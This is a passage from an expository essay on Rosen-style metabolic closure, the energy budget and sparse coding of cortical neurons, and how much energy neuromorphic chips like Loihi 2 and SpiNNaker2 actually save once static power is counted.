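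Bishop and Nasuto support their view with a robot that Nasuto helped to build, whose controller was a culture of living rat neurons. The robot showed no evidence of agency or understanding, which they attribute to the lack of a self-maintaining whole. The culture's simplicity and its isolation from the rest of a brain could also explain the result. Every neuron was metabolising, but on their view the system as a whole must also maintain itself. A chip that only imitates neurons is even further from meeting this requirement.

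Bishop and Nasuto define a self-maintaining whole using the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie. The efficient cause of a process is whatever brings it about. When an enzyme breaks down sugar, the enzyme is the efficient cause and the sugar is the material. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all its own efficient causes, even though it takes its materials from outside.

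Rosen's simplest model has three processes. H(X, Y) denotes the set of possible processes that turn things of type X into things of type Y.

- Metabolism, f, turns materials A into products B, so f belongs to H(A, B).
- Repair, Φ, uses a product b to make new copies of f, so Φ(b) = f.
- A third process, β, makes Φ from f, so β(f) = Φ.

Something must now make β, which seems to start a regress. Rosen's solution is to have b do β's job. Applying any repair process to b yields some metabolism, and applying Φ to b yields f. If no two possible repair processes yield the same metabolism from b, this step can be reversed to get Φ from f, which is what β does. The loop is then complete, because b comes from f, f comes from Φ, and Φ comes from f by way of b.

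### From the formal model to machines

Bishop and Nasuto stress Louie's result that closure is all or nothing. This is true in the model, because either every efficient cause has its source inside the system or at least one does not. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that gradually adding components could never turn a machine into a closed system, and they compare the attempt to stacking bricks to reach the Moon.

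That does not follow, because a system can acquire an all-or-nothing property through small steps. An electrical circuit is either open or closed, yet someone can build it one piece at a time, and the last piece closes it. Closure must also have arisen in nature at least once, since living things came from chemistry that was not alive. A machine that made 99 of its 100 kinds of working part would not be closed, but it could become closed by making the one remaining kind.

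Applying the model to real things also requires decisions that can't be derived from the mathematics. For example, human enzymes often need helper molecules derived from vitamins, which people have to get from food. Humans are not closed if those molecules count as efficient causes, but may be if they count as materials. Godfrey-Smith mentions a similar borderline case, *Carsonella*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of sap-sucking insects and lacks the genes for making its own membranes. Someone has to decide whether the system is *Carsonella* alone or *Carsonella* together with its host. Such decisions are awkward for Bishop and Nasuto, who object to computational descriptions because an observer must choose where a system ends and which of its states to count.

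The theorem does not exclude artificial systems either. Rosen uses "mechanism" for a system whose organisation comes from outside, so, unsurprisingly, no mechanism in his sense is closed. A machine in the everyday sense is something people build, and people might one day build one that produces all its own working parts. Bishop and Nasuto accept this, and say that a non-biological system with the same dynamics as a living one could in principle be conscious. The mathematics also has no term for experience, so it cannot link closure to experience. That link has to come from the claim about stakes, which faces the same questions from Schwitzgebel and problem of bacteria as the other views.

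Neuromorphic chips fail the closure condition because factories make their transistors. Running on mains power doesn't disqualify them, since a closed system may take energy and materials from outside. Their efficiency doesn't help them meet the condition, because Rosen's model contains no quantity of energy. A cell that wastes most of its food can be as fully closed as one that wastes almost none.

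## How a limited energy supply shaped the brain's code

The mildest metabolic view depends on the idea that a limited energy supply is part of the reason brains compute as they do. The best-developed argument for this idea is based on how rarely neurons fire. At any moment, most neurons in the cerebral cortex are silent or nearly so. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a receiver can learn from a signal, offers an explanation: if a spike uses much more energy than silence, a code with few spikes carries more information per joule. Applying this to the brain requires knowing how much energy a spike uses.

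### The energy budget of a spike

The voltage change in a spike takes a definite amount of charge, which the sodium-potassium pump later has to move back. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, used these facts to calculate the energy of a typical spike in the rodent cortex:

1. The membrane voltage changes by about 100 millivolts during a spike. The axon, the fibre that carries spikes to other cells, has about 4 centimetres of fine branches within the cortex. Multiplying the membrane's area by its capacitance per unit area and by the change in voltage gives the charge that has to enter. Together with the cell body and the dendrites, the branches that receive input, this comes to about 290 million sodium ions.
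2. Potassium starts to flow out while sodium is still flowing in, so the two flows partly cancel and more sodium has to enter. Attwell and Laughlin multiplied the minimum by four, a factor that came from the giant axon of the squid. This gives about 1.15 billion ions.
3. At three sodium ions per ATP molecule, pumping them out again uses about 384 million ATP molecules.
4. The spike reaches about 8,000 synapses, and about a quarter of them release a packet of the transmitter glutamate. Each packet uses about 164,000 ATP molecules, mainly because glutamate lets sodium into the receiving neuron, which then has to pump it out. The 2,000 packets together use about 328 million.

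Each spike uses about 710 million ATP molecules in total. A neuron that isn't firing still uses about 342 million a second to maintain its resting voltage, and the glial cell that supports it uses another 102 million a second.

Attwell and Laughlin checked the energy budget by scaling it up to a gram of tissue. At an average of four spikes a second, signalling would use 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, about the rate in a runner's leg muscles during a marathon. Adding 10 micromoles for other cellular work gives 40, near the middle of the measured range of 33 to 50.

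Pumping ions uses almost all of the brain's signalling energy. Making new proteins uses only about 2% of the rodent brain's ATP, and membrane lipid turnover uses perhaps another 5%. The brain's high energy use therefore comes much more from moving ions than from rebuilding its own molecules, although rebuilding distinguishes full metabolism from merely using stored energy.

Later recordings showed that the factor of four is wrong for mammals, because the sodium and potassium flows overlap much less in their neurons than in the squid axon. Cortical neurons take in only 1.24 times the minimum amount of sodium. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) recalculated the budget with this figure.

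| Process in the rodent cortex | Share of signalling energy, 2001 | Share of signalling energy, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of glutamate on receiving neurons | 34% | 50% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Transmitter release | 3% | 5% |
| Transmitter recycling | 3% | 4% |

Synapses and resting voltages account for larger shares of the revised budget only because spikes account for less. The new total, including housekeeping, is about 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, slightly below the measured range, which included the old total. Howarth and colleagues think the shortfall most likely comes from uncertainty about housekeeping, which they assumed to be a quarter of the total.

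Energy use is divided differently in other tissue. Jamadar and colleagues report that signalling takes about 70% of the energy in grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most synapses, but only 18% in white matter, which consists mainly of long insulated axons. Maintaining resting voltages takes 58% of the energy in white matter. They also report that long-range communication uses up to 35 times as much energy as computation within local circuits. In the cortex of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, Howarth and colleagues estimate that maintaining resting voltages takes 54% of the signalling energy. Much of this is used by granule cells, which are tiny but very numerous and have long axons. Neurons therefore use a lot of energy even when they are not firing, so firing less often can save only part of the total.

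### The most efficient firing rate

In 1969 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow introduced the phrase "economy of impulses" for the tendency of successive stages of the nervous system to represent the same thing with fewer spikes. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, extended this idea to energy. They showed that the code that can carry the most information is generally not the best one when energy use is considered, and that neurons should fire less as firing takes more energy.

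The simplest version of their argument divides time into short windows. In each window a neuron either stays silent, which uses 1 unit of energy, or spikes, which uses r units. Let p be the probability of a spike, and suppose that windows are independent of one another and that there is no noise. The average information in a window, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is greatest at p = 0.5, where each window carries one bit, because the receiver then has no idea which signal to expect. If p is close to 0 or 1, the receiver can usually guess the signal and learns little from it. The average energy per window is

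C(p) = 1 − p + rp.

The most efficient code maximises H(p)/C(p), the number of bits per unit of energy. At the maximum the derivative of this ratio is zero, so H′(p)C(p) = H(p)C′(p). Here H′(p) = log₂((1 − p)/p) and C′(p) = r − 1. After substituting these and multiplying out, most of the terms cancel and leave

log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or p = (1 − p)ʳ.

A signal with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits, so rarer signals carry more. The equation therefore means that, at the optimum, a spike carries exactly r times as much information as a silent window. It also uses r times as much energy, so both signals deliver the same number of bits per unit of energy. If spikes were more common, each would carry less information for the same energy, and the neuron could convey more bits per unit of energy by firing less.

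For r = 1, the solution is p = 0.5. Other values of r need a numerical solution, which a calculator can find by trial and error.

| Energy of a spike relative to silence (r) | Best spike probability (p) | Bits per window | Energy per window | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy if p were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
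| 100 | 0.033 | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

With r = 100, the most energy-efficient neuron fires in about one window in thirty. It sends a fifth as much information as a neuron that fires in half the windows, but about two and a half times as much per unit of energy. An animal could make up for the lower information rate by having more neurons, though the extra neurons would also use energy.

The energy budgets give a rough value for r. With the revised figure for spikes, one spike and its effects at synapses use about 450 million ATP molecules, about as many as a rodent neuron and its glial cell use in a second at rest. If a window lasts 10 milliseconds, r is therefore about 100, and the best firing rate is about three spikes a second. The choice of window is somewhat arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the best rate very strongly, since windows of 2 and 50 milliseconds give about five and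 two spikes a second. Average rates recorded in the cortex of freely moving rats lie between 1.5 and 4 spikes a second.

This agreement is encouraging, but recordings probably miss many neurons that rarely fire, so the true average may be lower. The agreement is also less impressive because the efficiency curve has a broad peak. With r = 100, a neuron that spiked in 2% or 6% of windows would achieve over 95% of the maximum efficiency, and one that spiked in 10% would achieve 88%. Many firing rates would therefore look nearly optimal, and selection for efficiency would barely favour one over another.

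The calculation also treats each neuron separately, whereas brains usually represent things by the joint activity of many. Attwell and Laughlin considered a group of neurons that has to represent 100 different conditions. The group could have 100 neurons, with a different one active for each condition, or 15 neurons with two active at a time, which gives 105 possible pairs. If active neurons fire four times a second, the second option uses about a quarter of the energy, because there are far fewer resting neurons to maintain. With three active neurons out of 10, the saving is slightly smaller. The 2012 revision's lower estimate of the energy per spike reverses this order, making three out of 10 slightly better than two out of 15. An energy-efficient code is therefore sparse but not as sparse as possible, and the ideal fraction of active neurons depends on the details of the model.

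### How many cortical neurons can fire at once

The calculation above finds the code that conveys the most information per unit of energy, but it doesn't limit total energy use, so an efficient code can still use more energy than the brain has. *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing* (Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry, 2001) also considers how to send information as fast as possible when power is limited.

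*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimated how much firing the human cortex's energy supply can sustain. Human cortical neurons have longer branches and more synapses (about 17,500 each) than those of rats, so Lennie scaled up Attwell and Laughlin's figures to get 2.4 billion ATP molecules per spike, 3.3 times the figure for a rat. Lennie then took the cortex's total energy use from brain scans of glucose consumption and subtracted the half that goes to work other than pumping ions, as well as the energy that maintains resting voltages. The remainder, plus small amounts for calcium and transmitter recycling, came to only about 13% of the cortex's energy, which was the share available for spikes and their effects.

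The cortex's energy supply is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or one spike every six seconds. But neurons engaged in a task can fire much faster. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the supply allows only one neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment, even if all the others are silent. If every cortical neuron averaged 1.8 spikes a second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 spikes a second it would use more than the whole body.

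The exact average is uncertain, changing from 0.02 to 0.30 spikes a second as the pump's assumed share of the energy goes from 40% to 60%. When Lennie chose extreme values for several quantities at once, all of which allowed more firing, the average rose to 0.94. Lennie also used the old factor of four. Replacing it with 1.24 raises the average only to about 0.22, because synapses account for most of the energy of a human spike. About one neuron in 230 could then be strongly active. All these estimates imply that only a small minority of neurons can be strongly active at once.

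The brain's energy supply limits cortical activity more tightly than efficiency alone would. Lennie used Levy and Baxter's analysis to estimate that about 3% of neurons should be active in an energy-efficient code. But if 3% of neurons were sending strong signals in every part of the cortex, they would use more energy than the cortex receives. At that level of activity, less than a tenth of the cortex could be working at any time. Lennie infers that the brain needs ways to direct energy to the regions that need it, such as local changes in blood flow, and suggests that attention may partly serve this purpose.

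The estimate assumes that the brain cannot get more energy than it normally uses. Lennie bases this on the finding that total consumption hardly changes with mental activity. But steady consumption could equally reflect steady demand, in which case the supply might be able to deliver more. Some parts of the brain can receive more than usual. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to watching a flickering pattern. Lennie calculates that even this increase would allow only between one in 63 and one in 25 visual neurons to fire 50 times a second.

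### Whether neurons follow the energetic optimum

Lennie calculated the firing rate from the energy supply rather than measuring it, so the calculation alone cannot show that energy made the code sparse. The neuroscientist David Heeger and colleagues compared brain scans with recordings from neurons and also concluded that only a small fraction of visual neurons is active at once. This is independent evidence that the code is sparse, but it does not show that limited energy is the cause.

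Some researchers have looked for a more specific sign of efficiency in how a neuron's firing varies over time. For a given average spike count, a code without noise carries the most information when the counts follow an exponential distribution, in which low counts are common and higher counts are steadily rarer. Neurons in the visual cortex often show roughly this pattern, which led to the suggestion that they use it to save energy. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) doubt that the pattern is good evidence of metabolic efficiency, because real neurons are noisy and their best distribution may be different. The pattern may also arise simply because a neuron that fires only when fluctuating input pushes it past a threshold will be quiet most of the time, whether or not this saves energy.

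Sparse codes have advantages besides saving energy, so a brain with unlimited energy might still use one. They help a network store many memories without confusing them. Suppose each memory is a set of active neurons in a network of 1,000. If 500 neurons are active in each memory, two unrelated memories will share about 250, and recalling one may easily activate parts of the other. If only 20 are active, they will share fewer than one on average. Sparse codes can also remove redundancy from sensory signals, since neighbouring points in a visual scene tend to look alike and a brain gains little from reporting each one separately.

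These explanations are compatible with the energetic one. Evolution may have favoured sparse firing because it improved memory, with energy savings as a side benefit, or the reverse. But their predictions sometimes differ. If energy is a major cause, firing should become sparser when spikes use more energy or fuel becomes scarcer, even if the demands on memory stay the same. Comparing species is a weak test of this because human and rat brains differ in many other ways. Changing an individual animal's energy supply is a better test, and researchers have done this by restricting the food of mice.

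Saving energy also cannot be the only pressure on the brain, because a completely silent brain would use the least. Jamadar and colleagues note that the human brain uses a lot of energy and supports flexible, complex behaviour, while reptiles have smaller brains that use less energy and support a more stereotyped range of actions. They also describe theoretical work on why cortical activity isn't even sparser. On this account, some spikes that look wasteful are background activity that helps the brain respond quickly when a task begins, and they increase energy use only modestly.

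### Scarcity in the past and scarcity now

The claim that brains are energetically constrained has two possible meanings, and either could be true without the other. It can mean that scarce energy led evolution to favour sparse codes and other ways of saving energy, or that a living brain is under energetic pressure while it works.

Many neuroscientists accept some version of the claim that a limited energy supply shaped the brain's evolution. It is plausible because food was often scarce for our ancestors and the brain takes a fifth of the body's resting energy, which left ample scope for selection to favour more efficient brains. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, list energy, geometry and biophysics among the constraints that governed the evolution of cortical networks. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, connects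 energy limits to the brain's tendency to work slowly, inexactly and chemically wherever possible. Chirimuuta argues that the same pressure favoured processing that exploits the particular properties of living cells.

Most of the evidence is indirect, however. It shows that sparse codes save energy and that brains use them, but not how much of the sparseness evolved for that reason. Jamadar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work on how evolution balanced energy use against function rests on modelling and needs experimental tests. The evidence strongly supports energy as one cause among several, but it doesn't show that energy was the only cause or that neurons operate exactly at the calculated optimum.

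The brain's dependence on its fuel supply is very well established, since it soon fails if that supply stops. It is less certain that a healthy, well-fed brain works close to its energy limit. Lennie's figures suggest that it does, if normal consumption really is a ceiling. Krichmar and colleagues describe how neurons can respond to a change by shifting the timing of their spikes without adding many new ones, which helps keep total energy use steady. We would expect this from a brain with little energy to spare, but a brain could also behave this way because it evolved to save energy, even if its supply is not tight now.

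A machine can have a brain-like code without being short of energy. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* describes networks that were penalised during training for the estimated energy that similar activity would use in an animal's brain. The networks learned to predict their sensory input and suppress the parts they predicted, a strategy that many neuroscientists attribute to the brain. The penalty shaped the networks' activity as scarcity may have shaped the brain's, but it was only a number in the training procedure. The networks never ran short of energy, and an inefficient computer could run them as well as an efficient one.

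Sparse firing can also save energy on a neuromorphic chip, and Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that the theory of efficient codes may apply to low-power electronics as well as to sensory neurons. The equation p = (1 − p)ʳ depends only on the ratio of two energies, so it holds equally for a neuron that will die without glucose and a circuit that an engineer can switch off and on again. A chip's sparse code is therefore no evidence that the chip is under the same kind of pressure as a brain.

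## How neuromorphic chips save energy, and how much

A sparse code saves energy in a brain because a neuron uses far more energy when it spikes than when it is silent. On a chip, the saving depends on how much power the chip draws when its neurons are silent. Many published figures leave that power out, which is one reason estimates of how much energy the chips save vary widely.

### Four ways of saving energy

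Event-driven operation saves energy by switching circuits only when they have something to process. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* (2026) tested a small chip called Xylo as the controller for an implant that sends electrical pulses into the brain. Xylo's power falls below 100 microwatts when no spikes arrive. Larger chips are often only partly event-driven. Intel's Loihi 2 runs in time steps, with every core waiting for the slowest one before the next step begins, and even a silent neuron uses some energy in each step (Oh and Lee, *SpikeBill*, 2026). On SpiNNaker2, a timer wakes the cores at regular intervals, such as every millisecond, according to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026).

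Placing memory beside computation reduces the energy used to move data. A conventional computer often stores a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, in a separate memory chip. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, put one 64-bit read from such a chip at about 1,300 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with about 0.05 picojoules for a simple addition in their model. Neuromorphic chips keep the weights in small memories inside each core, where reading them takes much less energy. Oh and Lee estimate that a synaptic event on Loihi 2, in which one spike arrives at one synapse, takes about 23 picojoules, mostly to read the weight. The saving shrinks when a network is too big for the chip's own memory. SpiNNaker2 then has to fetch data from outside, and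 for some types of network layer this takes most of the running time.

Spiking chips also save energy by doing simpler arithmetic. A conventional network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A spike is either present or absent, so a spiking chip only needs to add the weight when a spike arrives. The usual figures, for an older generation of chips, are 4.6 picojoules for a multiplication with an addition and 0.9 for an addition alone. Analog circuits can add without digital arithmetic. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how inputs reach BrainScaleS-2 as pulses of current, whose charge builds up a voltage that represents their sum. A converter then turns the voltage into an 8-bit number for the digital circuits, and this conversion also takes energy.

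Sparsity reduces the number of synaptic events a chip handles. If one neuron in ten fires instead of all of them, there are a tenth as many events. Connections can also be sparse. Doubling the number of neurons quadruples the connections in a network where every neuron connects to every other, but only doubles them in a network with a fixed number of connections per neuron. Chiel and colleagues draw this contrast between the dense processors used for most AI, whose energy use grows with the square of the number of neurons, and brains, whose energy use grows in proportion to that number.

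### When static power cancels the gain

A simple equation shows how much these savings matter to a chip's total power:

P = P_static + E × R

Here E is the energy of one synaptic event and R is the number of events per second, so E × R is the dynamic power, the part that depends on activity. P_static is the power the chip draws even when there are no synaptic events. Much of it comes from leakage, the small current that flows through transistors when they are not switching. For simplicity, the equation leaves out the energy that real chips also use to update neurons and route spikes.

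Sparsity reduces R but not P_static. For example, a neuromorphic chip might have a static power of 1 watt and use 20 picojoules per event, while a conventional chip might use the same energy per operation but have a static power of only 0.1 watts.

| Chip and activity | Events per second | Static power | Dynamic power | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic, dense | 50 billion | 1 W | 1 W | 2 W |
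| Neuromorphic, 10 times sparser | 5 billion | 1 W | 0.1 W | 1.1 W |
| Neuromorphic, 100 times sparser | 0.5 billion | 1 W | 0.01 W | 1.01 W |
| Conventional, dense | 50 billion | 0.1 W | 1 W | 1.1 W |

Cutting activity by 90% reduces the neuromorphic chip's total power by only 45%, and the next 90% cut saves very little. At 5 billion events, the neuromorphic chip uses the same power as the conventional chip at 50 billion, because its higher static power cancels the entire saving from sparsity.

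Nesbit, Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring*, used Loihi 2 to detect faults in toy cars from their sound. Each analysis took 0.043 millijoules of dynamic energy, 126 times less than on a Tesla V100S, a graphics processing unit (GPU) made for data centres. But 16.05 of the 16.2 watts that the Loihi 2 system drew were static, so its total energy per analysis was 4.6 millijoules, only about half the GPU's 9.5.

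The system had 16 chips, although the network would probably fit on one. Nesbit and colleagues project that a single-chip system would use 0.54 millijoules per analysis, about 18 times less than the GPU. Most of the 16-chip system's static power came from ordinary processors alongside the neuromorphic cores, so the waste was not inherent in the neuromorphic design.

The test ran analyses one after another as fast as possible, which spreads the static power over many results. A real monitor would need only about one result per second, since each sample covers a second of sound. If the 16-chip system stayed fully on, it would use about 16 joules per result and the GPU about 26. Dynamic energy would be a small part of either total, so the 126-fold difference in it would hardly matter. Engineers can reduce static power by switching off unused parts, but a monitor has to keep some circuits on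 to detect new input.

SpiNNaker2 shows the same effect. At its lower voltage, the chip draws 235 milliwatts with all its cores asleep and 425 milliwatts with all of them busy. In a hand-gesture recognition test, running at this voltage instead of the higher one reduced the power but took three times as long, so the task used 2.0 joules instead of 1.0. The setting that used the least energy, 0.74 joules, applied the higher voltage only in busy cores and steps.

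### TrueNorth and the first Loihi

IBM's TrueNorth chip, which has a million neurons and 256 million synapses, made the low power use of neuromorphic chips widely known. Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza reported in *Science* in 2014 that it used 63 milliwatts while processing video at 30 frames per second. *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014), by the project's leader, Modha, gives its power as 70 milliwatts and its efficiency as 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt. Later accounts sometimes drop "per watt" and say the chip performs 46 billion operations per second at 70 milliwatts. The correct figure at that power is about 3.2 billion, so the mistake makes TrueNorth look about 14 times as efficient as it was.

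*Adaptive Extreme Edge Computing for Wearable Devices* (2020) lists 26 picojoules per synaptic operation for TrueNorth and 23.6 for the first Loihi, but the two figures cover different things. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) distinguishes a global figure, which divides a chip's total power by its rate of operations, from an incremental figure, which counts only the extra energy of one more operation. TrueNorth's figure is global. The first Loihi's covers only the synaptic operation, and *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adds 81 picojoules for each neuron update when it estimates the energy of a drone controller.

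Some analog chips use only a few tenths of a picojoule per extra operation, but *A 0.086-mm² 12.7-pJ/SOP 64k-Synapse 256-Neuron Online-Learning Digital Spiking Neuromorphic Processor* (2018) points out that this excludes leakage, idle power and the routing of spikes. When these are included, one such chip, DYNAPs, uses about 30 picojoules per operation. The digital chip ODIN becomes less efficient as it slows towards the brain's pace, because its static power is spread over fewer operations. It uses 12.7 picojoules per operation at top speed and 54 when its neurons fire at a biological rate of 10 spikes a second.

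### Measurements on current systems

Recent tests mostly involve small tasks in which data arrives continuously. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) used Loihi 2 to remove noise from audio. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (Rosen, Gaurav and Yi, 2026) used the same chip to simulate all 302 neurons of a tiny worm. Several tests compare neuromorphic chips with Nvidia's Jetsons, which are small computers for robots and other devices.

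| Test | Baseline | How much less energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, machine sounds (Nesbit and colleagues) | Tesla V100S GPU | 2.1 times in total, 126 times dynamic | Excludes the initial processing of the sound |
| Loihi 2, audio denoising (*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity*) | Jetson Orin Nano | 32 times, or 3.3 times if the Jetson processes ten steps together | Operation at real-time speed; the Jetson used 32-bit numbers, Loihi 2 mostly shorter ones |
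| Loihi 2, worm neurons (Rosen and colleagues) | The simulator NEURON on a conventional computer | Roughly 900 to 2,300 times, from the reported power and run times | Mostly a shorter run; power fell only 1.8 to 1.9 times |
| SpiNNaker2, language model (*The SpiNNaker2 chip*) | A100 GPU | 18 times | One input at a time; SpiNNaker2 took 8 times as long |
| Xylo, brain stimulation (*Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*) | Jetson | 28 times | The core of the Xylo chip against the whole Jetson system |

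These savings are substantial, but their size depends heavily on the baseline. GPUs work most efficiently on large batches of inputs, and most of these tests gave them one input at a time. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) found that batching reduced a Jetson's energy per sample by a factor of up to 20 on a speech task. The comparison with single inputs is fair for a hearing aid or a robot, which cannot wait for a batch to fill, but not for a data centre that serves many users at once. The baseline for the worm simulation was NEURON, a general tool for biologists, and its optimised version, CoreNEURON, might have narrowed the gap.

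Some comparisons also include the energy use of more parts of one machine than of the other. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) notes that its power figure for Loihi 2 covers only the chip, while its figure for the Jetson covers a whole system. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports much lower dynamic energy than on a GPU, but does not compare total energy, and the GPU was usually faster. Moving data on and off a chip can also use more energy than the computation. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), SpiNNaker2 used less energy than a conventional processor or GPU to run the network, but 10 to 100 times more to communicate with the outside.

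Measurements at the wall socket avoid this problem. *Constructive community race* (2025) describes how researchers measured the original SpiNNaker this way, including its power supplies and cooling fans. For BrainScaleS-2, *Sustainable operation of research infrastructure for novel computing* (2025) reports less than 1 watt for each analog chip but up to 120 watts for a drawer holding two complete systems. Most of that power goes to supporting equipment, which a commercial product could reduce.

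Whether a chip saves energy also depends on the type of computation. SpiNNaker2 used about a twentieth of an A100's energy on a small layer that multiplies one list of inputs by a table of weights. On a large layer that multiplies two tables, it used four times as much energy as the A100 because it had to move a lot of data to and from off-chip memory.

### Whether the spikes themselves save energy

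Much of the evidence for spiking networks comes from estimates instead of measurements. Oh and Lee surveyed 17 recent papers on spiking transformers and language models (a transformer is the type of network behind most large language models). Thirteen of them counted the arithmetic operations and multiplied by a standard energy for each, and none measured energy on a neuromorphic chip. Oh and Lee then simulated three published networks on a system of Loihi 2 chips. For one that classifies images, the estimate grew as follows:

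1. The original paper reported 4.5 millijoules per image.
2. Counting one operation for each spike at each synapse, as a chip would, gives 8.5.
3. Including the energy to read a weight each time gives 185.
4. Adding neuron updates and the routing of spikes gives 249.
5. Adding static power gives 353, or 78 times the original figure.

For the other two networks, the estimates were 30 and 42 times the reported figures. These results are uncertain because Oh and Lee fitted their energy values for Loihi 2 to a single measured task, and the simulator failed badly on another. Even under the most favourable assumptions, every network's estimate was at least 10 times its reported figure. The analysis did not include conventional networks, so it does not show that they would use less energy.

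Yan and colleagues compared each spiking network with a matching quantised one, a conventional network that rounds its numbers to a few bits. A neuron that can spike once in each of T steps can produce any spike count from 0 to T, so a conventional neuron needs log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up, to represent the same range. With seven steps, three bits are enough.

Each spike takes little energy, but a spiking network may need several spikes to convey one number, and each can require another read of the same weight. With five steps and a 10% chance of a spike in each, the spiking network averages 0.5 reads per connection. A quantised network reads a weight once for each input that isn't zero. Conventional networks often contain many zeros, because a common operation called ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. If 80% of the inputs are zero, the quantised network averages 0.2 reads per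 connection. Spikes carry less data and need no multiplication, so the spiking network can make somewhat more than 0.2 reads and still use less energy. In the model, it uses less energy at five steps if its spike rate is below about 5.7%.

Yan and colleagues then put the activity of trained networks into this model. On a set of small images, a spiking network with three steps used 1% less energy than its non-spiking counterpart, but both classified only about 82% of them correctly. With five steps, both reached 92%, and the spiking network used 41% more energy. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (2023) found a similar pattern for a common image operation, which took 13.1 nanojoules per step with spikes and 24.1 without. If both networks are equally sparse, the spiking one uses less energy with one step and more with two. *STEP* (2025) reports that a spiking transformer used slightly less energy for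 arithmetic than a quantised one, but more once memory was included.

*BiSpikCLM* (2026), which presents a spiking language model, argues that spiking networks save energy because they are sparse over time, which is hard to achieve in quantised networks. This difference is real, but the calculation by Yan and colleagues already includes the sparsity of both. *Sustainable AI* (2025) makes a better argument. It accepts that optimised conventional networks usually use less energy unless the spiking network is very sparse and uses few time steps, but points out that tests designed for both kinds mostly restrict spiking networks to fixed time steps. Such tests may favour conventional networks and cannot show what spiking networks could do in continuous time.

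Energy savings also depend on the task. A still image contains no timing, so a spiking network takes several steps to process what a conventional network can process in one. Sound, or data from a camera that records only changes in brightness, unfolds over time, so the extra steps may not be wasted. Hardware can also reuse a weight for several steps without reading it from memory again, which improves the energy efficiency of spiking networks.

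The energy savings from neuromorphic hardware are better established than the savings from spikes. Yan and colleagues assumed the same kind of hardware for both the spiking and non-spiking networks, with memory beside computation and the ability to skip zeros, so their comparison doesn't test whether the hardware itself saves energy. Skipping individual operations on a GPU often saves little, because GPUs depend on large, regular calculations. Several of the successes in the table above did not use simple all-or-nothing spikes. For instance, the network that processed the sounds of toy cars was a conventional one that passed whole numbers between its neurons.

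### How sparsity gets into a chip

Some sparsity comes from the design, because a neuron with a higher threshold sends fewer spikes. In the language model on SpiNNaker2, neurons passed on a value only when it crossed a threshold, which removed most of the communication between them.

Training can also produce sparsity. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss, which usually measures its errors. Engineers can add a penalty for activity:

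loss = error + λ × activity

The constant λ sets how much extra error training will accept for a given reduction in activity. If λ is 0.01 and activity is the average number of spikes per input, training will tend to remove a spike unless doing so would raise the error by more than 0.01. Spikes carry no penalty when λ is zero, but if λ is too large, the network stops spiking and is no longer useful. Nesbit and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind, but only on the 12 to 32 neurons in the narrowest layer of their network, so it probably had little effect on the chip's energy use.

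Penalizing a network's energy use can have effects that nobody specified. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, networks trained with such a penalty learned to predict their input, even though the penalty had no term for prediction. Responding only to surprises takes less activity, so both the prediction and the sparse activity were by-products of saving energy.

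### Whether chips reproduce the brain's efficient code

A chip with the same proportion of active neurons as a brain may not have an energy-efficient code. The most efficient spike probability, p, satisfies p = (1 − p)ʳ, where r is the energy of a time step with a spike divided by the energy of a silent one, and r can be very different on a chip than in a brain.

Suppose a chip uses 81 picojoules to update a neuron and 23.6 per synaptic operation, as the first Loihi does, and each neuron connects to 100 others. A silent step then uses 81 picojoules, and a step with a spike uses 81 + 2,360 = 2,441. The ratio r is about 30, and the best spike probability is about 8%. If the chip has a million neurons and draws 1 watt of static power, even when idle, each neuron's share adds 1,000 picojoules to every one-millisecond step, whether it spikes or not. This lowers r to about 3.2 and raises the best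 spike probability to about 31%.

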